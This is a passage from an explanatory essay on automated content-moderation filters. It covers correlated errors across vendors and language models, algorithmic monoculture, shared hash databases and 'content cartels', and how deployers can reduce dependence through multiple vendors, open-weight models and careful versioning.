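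Real filters' errors fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) measured this overlap for commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On one dataset, three services had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts. Instead, all three were wrong on 6.5%, out of a possible maximum of 11.0%, the lowest of the three error rates. These services weren't moderation tools, but the same calculation would work for filters.

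Improvements to one service rarely fixed the mistakes it shared with all the others. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 of its mistakes on that dataset, none of them on texts that both its rivals had got wrong. Across all the datasets, only about 10% of the corrections were on items that every other service had misjudged. If filters behave similarly, a person whose dialect they all misclassify may wait a long time for better products to help.

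Different language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who switches between leading laboratories may therefore get less variety than expected.

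Filters that share a base model don't necessarily make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad results from every system. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Two filters built on Gemma 2 could therefore behave quite differently. If the same tool labelled the training data for filters from rival companies, those filters could have more in common than expected.

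### Does the argument from hiring apply?

Much of the theory about decision-makers making the same errors is about employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when a group of decision-makers adopts the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone. Researchers call this shared use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Other critics object mainly that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out of every job.

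Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the number of jobs limits how many people can be shut out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Someone the first employer ranks second may be the next employer's first choice, because the top candidate is no longer available.

This reply works for hiring but not for filters. A forum blocks every post that scores above its threshold rather than filling a fixed number of places, so a block on one platform doesn't make room on another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every employer hires everyone who passes a fixed score. The objection they reject for hiring is therefore much stronger for moderation.

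Their other main argument for sharing is that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm, and this does apply to filters. A vendor that stops its filter from flagging the word "gay" fixes the problem for every customer at once. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a platform that uses the same filter as its competitors can't find it by comparing its results with theirs.

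Sharing a filter can be an advantage for content that should be blocked. Suppose five platforms each miss 20% of terrorist videos. If their mistakes are independent, someone who uploads a video to all five will get it onto at least one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If they share a filter, the figure is 20%. This is a serious argument for sharing when the material does great harm wherever it appears.

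### Shared databases and "content cartels"

Platforms have cooperated in this way against child sexual abuse images for years. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint called a hash. Non-profit organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, and platforms can automatically block uploads that match. Once a person has identified an image, thousands of companies can recognise copies without showing them to their own moderators.

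Douek considers this a relatively strong case for cooperation, because the harm is severe and almost everyone agrees on what belongs in the database. Even so, errors can spread widely. In 2008 a British organisation added a Scorpions album cover to its database. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

Technology companies later built a similar database for terrorist content, run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Terrorist content is much harder to judge, because journalists and human rights groups share terrorist videos for good reasons. Only members know what the database contains or who added each item, and Douek found no established way for outsiders to challenge an entry. One company's wrong decision can lead all the others to remove the same content. She calls such arrangements "content cartels",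 in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. Cooperation can also make a decision seem more legitimate than it is, since each company can cite the others' agreement.

Small platforms have the most to gain from sharing. JustPaste.it, a site run by one man in Poland, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in that language. The shared database allowed him to remove known propaganda instead. Sharing can also stop banned groups from moving to another site. Douek proposes keeping cooperation where it's useful and building in independent oversight from the start.

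She also mentions Perspective as a way for one company's biases to reach other platforms. If platforms all use the same fixed-policy filter at its default settings, the effect on users is much the same as a cartel's and even harder to see, although the platforms haven't agreed on anything and may not know who the other customers are. A policy-reading filter lets platforms share a tool without sharing rules, although they may still share the tool's mistakes.

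Many moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops complained that the industry lacks agreed standards, but they also said that global rules tend to reflect Western views. Agreeing on what "threat" and "recall" mean would help with the first problem without making the second worse, whereas a single list of forbidden speech would make the second worse.

### What a deployer can do

Using several vendors is the obvious precaution. It protects a platform when one service fails, provided the others don't run on the same model. It does less to prevent mistakes than many people expect. Suppose a platform blocks a post only if two filters both flag it, and each wrongly flags a share *p* of acceptable posts. If *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

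share of acceptable posts blocked = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With *p* = 2% and independent mistakes, the platform would wrongly block 0.04% of acceptable posts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of language models that judged whether claims were true. At that correlation, the platform would wrongly block 0.53%, about a quarter of the rate for one filter but 13 times the rate for independent mistakes. Requiring both filters to agree would also let more violations through. If each filter catches 80% of violations and their misses have the same correlation, both would catch only 68%.

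The platform could instead have a person review the posts on which the two filters disagree. In this example, that would be about 2.9% of acceptable posts, or roughly 590 reviews a day for the forum with 20,000 daily messages. At ten cents each, the reviews would cost about $21,500 a year, compared with the forum's whole Hive bill of $3,650.

Two filters work better together when they have similar error rates on the deployer's own content and make their mistakes on different posts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed only 8% of harmful content, while OLMo had few false alarms but missed more harmful content than any other model. Although these two models make different mistakes, requiring both to flag a post would mostly reproduce OLMo's decisions, because Llama flags most posts.

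A written policy is easier to take to a new vendor than a trained classifier is, but two models can apply the same text differently, as the Bluesky tests showed. The deployer should keep a dated copy of every version of the policy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people often track changes to these instructions no more carefully than vendors track changes to their models.

Contracts can require notice before a service closes. A few weeks' notice is too short, because a deployer needs time to choose and test a replacement and run both filters together for a while. A vendor that is losing interest could also hand its filter to another organization. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the industry consortium MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines, and think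 doing so would cost it very little.

Open-weight filters offer the strongest protection against withdrawal. ROOST worked with OpenAI on the release of one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Its article *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That's essentially true of copies people have already downloaded, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets them keep using and changing the model. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to release another version when slang changes or someone finds a way to evade this one. ROOST also runs a community where people who use such models can share what they learn, which could replace some of OpenAI's support if it ended.

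Popular open-source software can also expose many users at once. On May 11, 2026, someone published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package on the main public site for Python software. CraftedSignal's *Malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 Package Published to PyPI* (2026) reports that security researchers identified it within about two hours, and advises anyone who installed that version to treat the computer as potentially compromised. Deployers can reduce this risk by staying on a version they have checked instead of installing every update automatically.

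A free model from a large laboratory reduces dependence only if the deployer gets a copy. OpenAI's free moderation API doesn't provide one. Its list of 13 categories is fixed, and OpenAI can change the model while keeping the name that customers use for it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this recreates the conditions that made people dependent on Perspective.

A deployer that uses gpt-oss-safeguard or Mistral's Shieldstral still depends on a laboratory for the next model and inherits the current one's mistakes, but it can keep the current model until it has tested a better one. Shieldstral can run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). A forum that can't run a model itself can rent an open-weight one from a cloud company. If the price rises, it can move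 the same weights to another host, keep its policy, and expect nearly the same scores.
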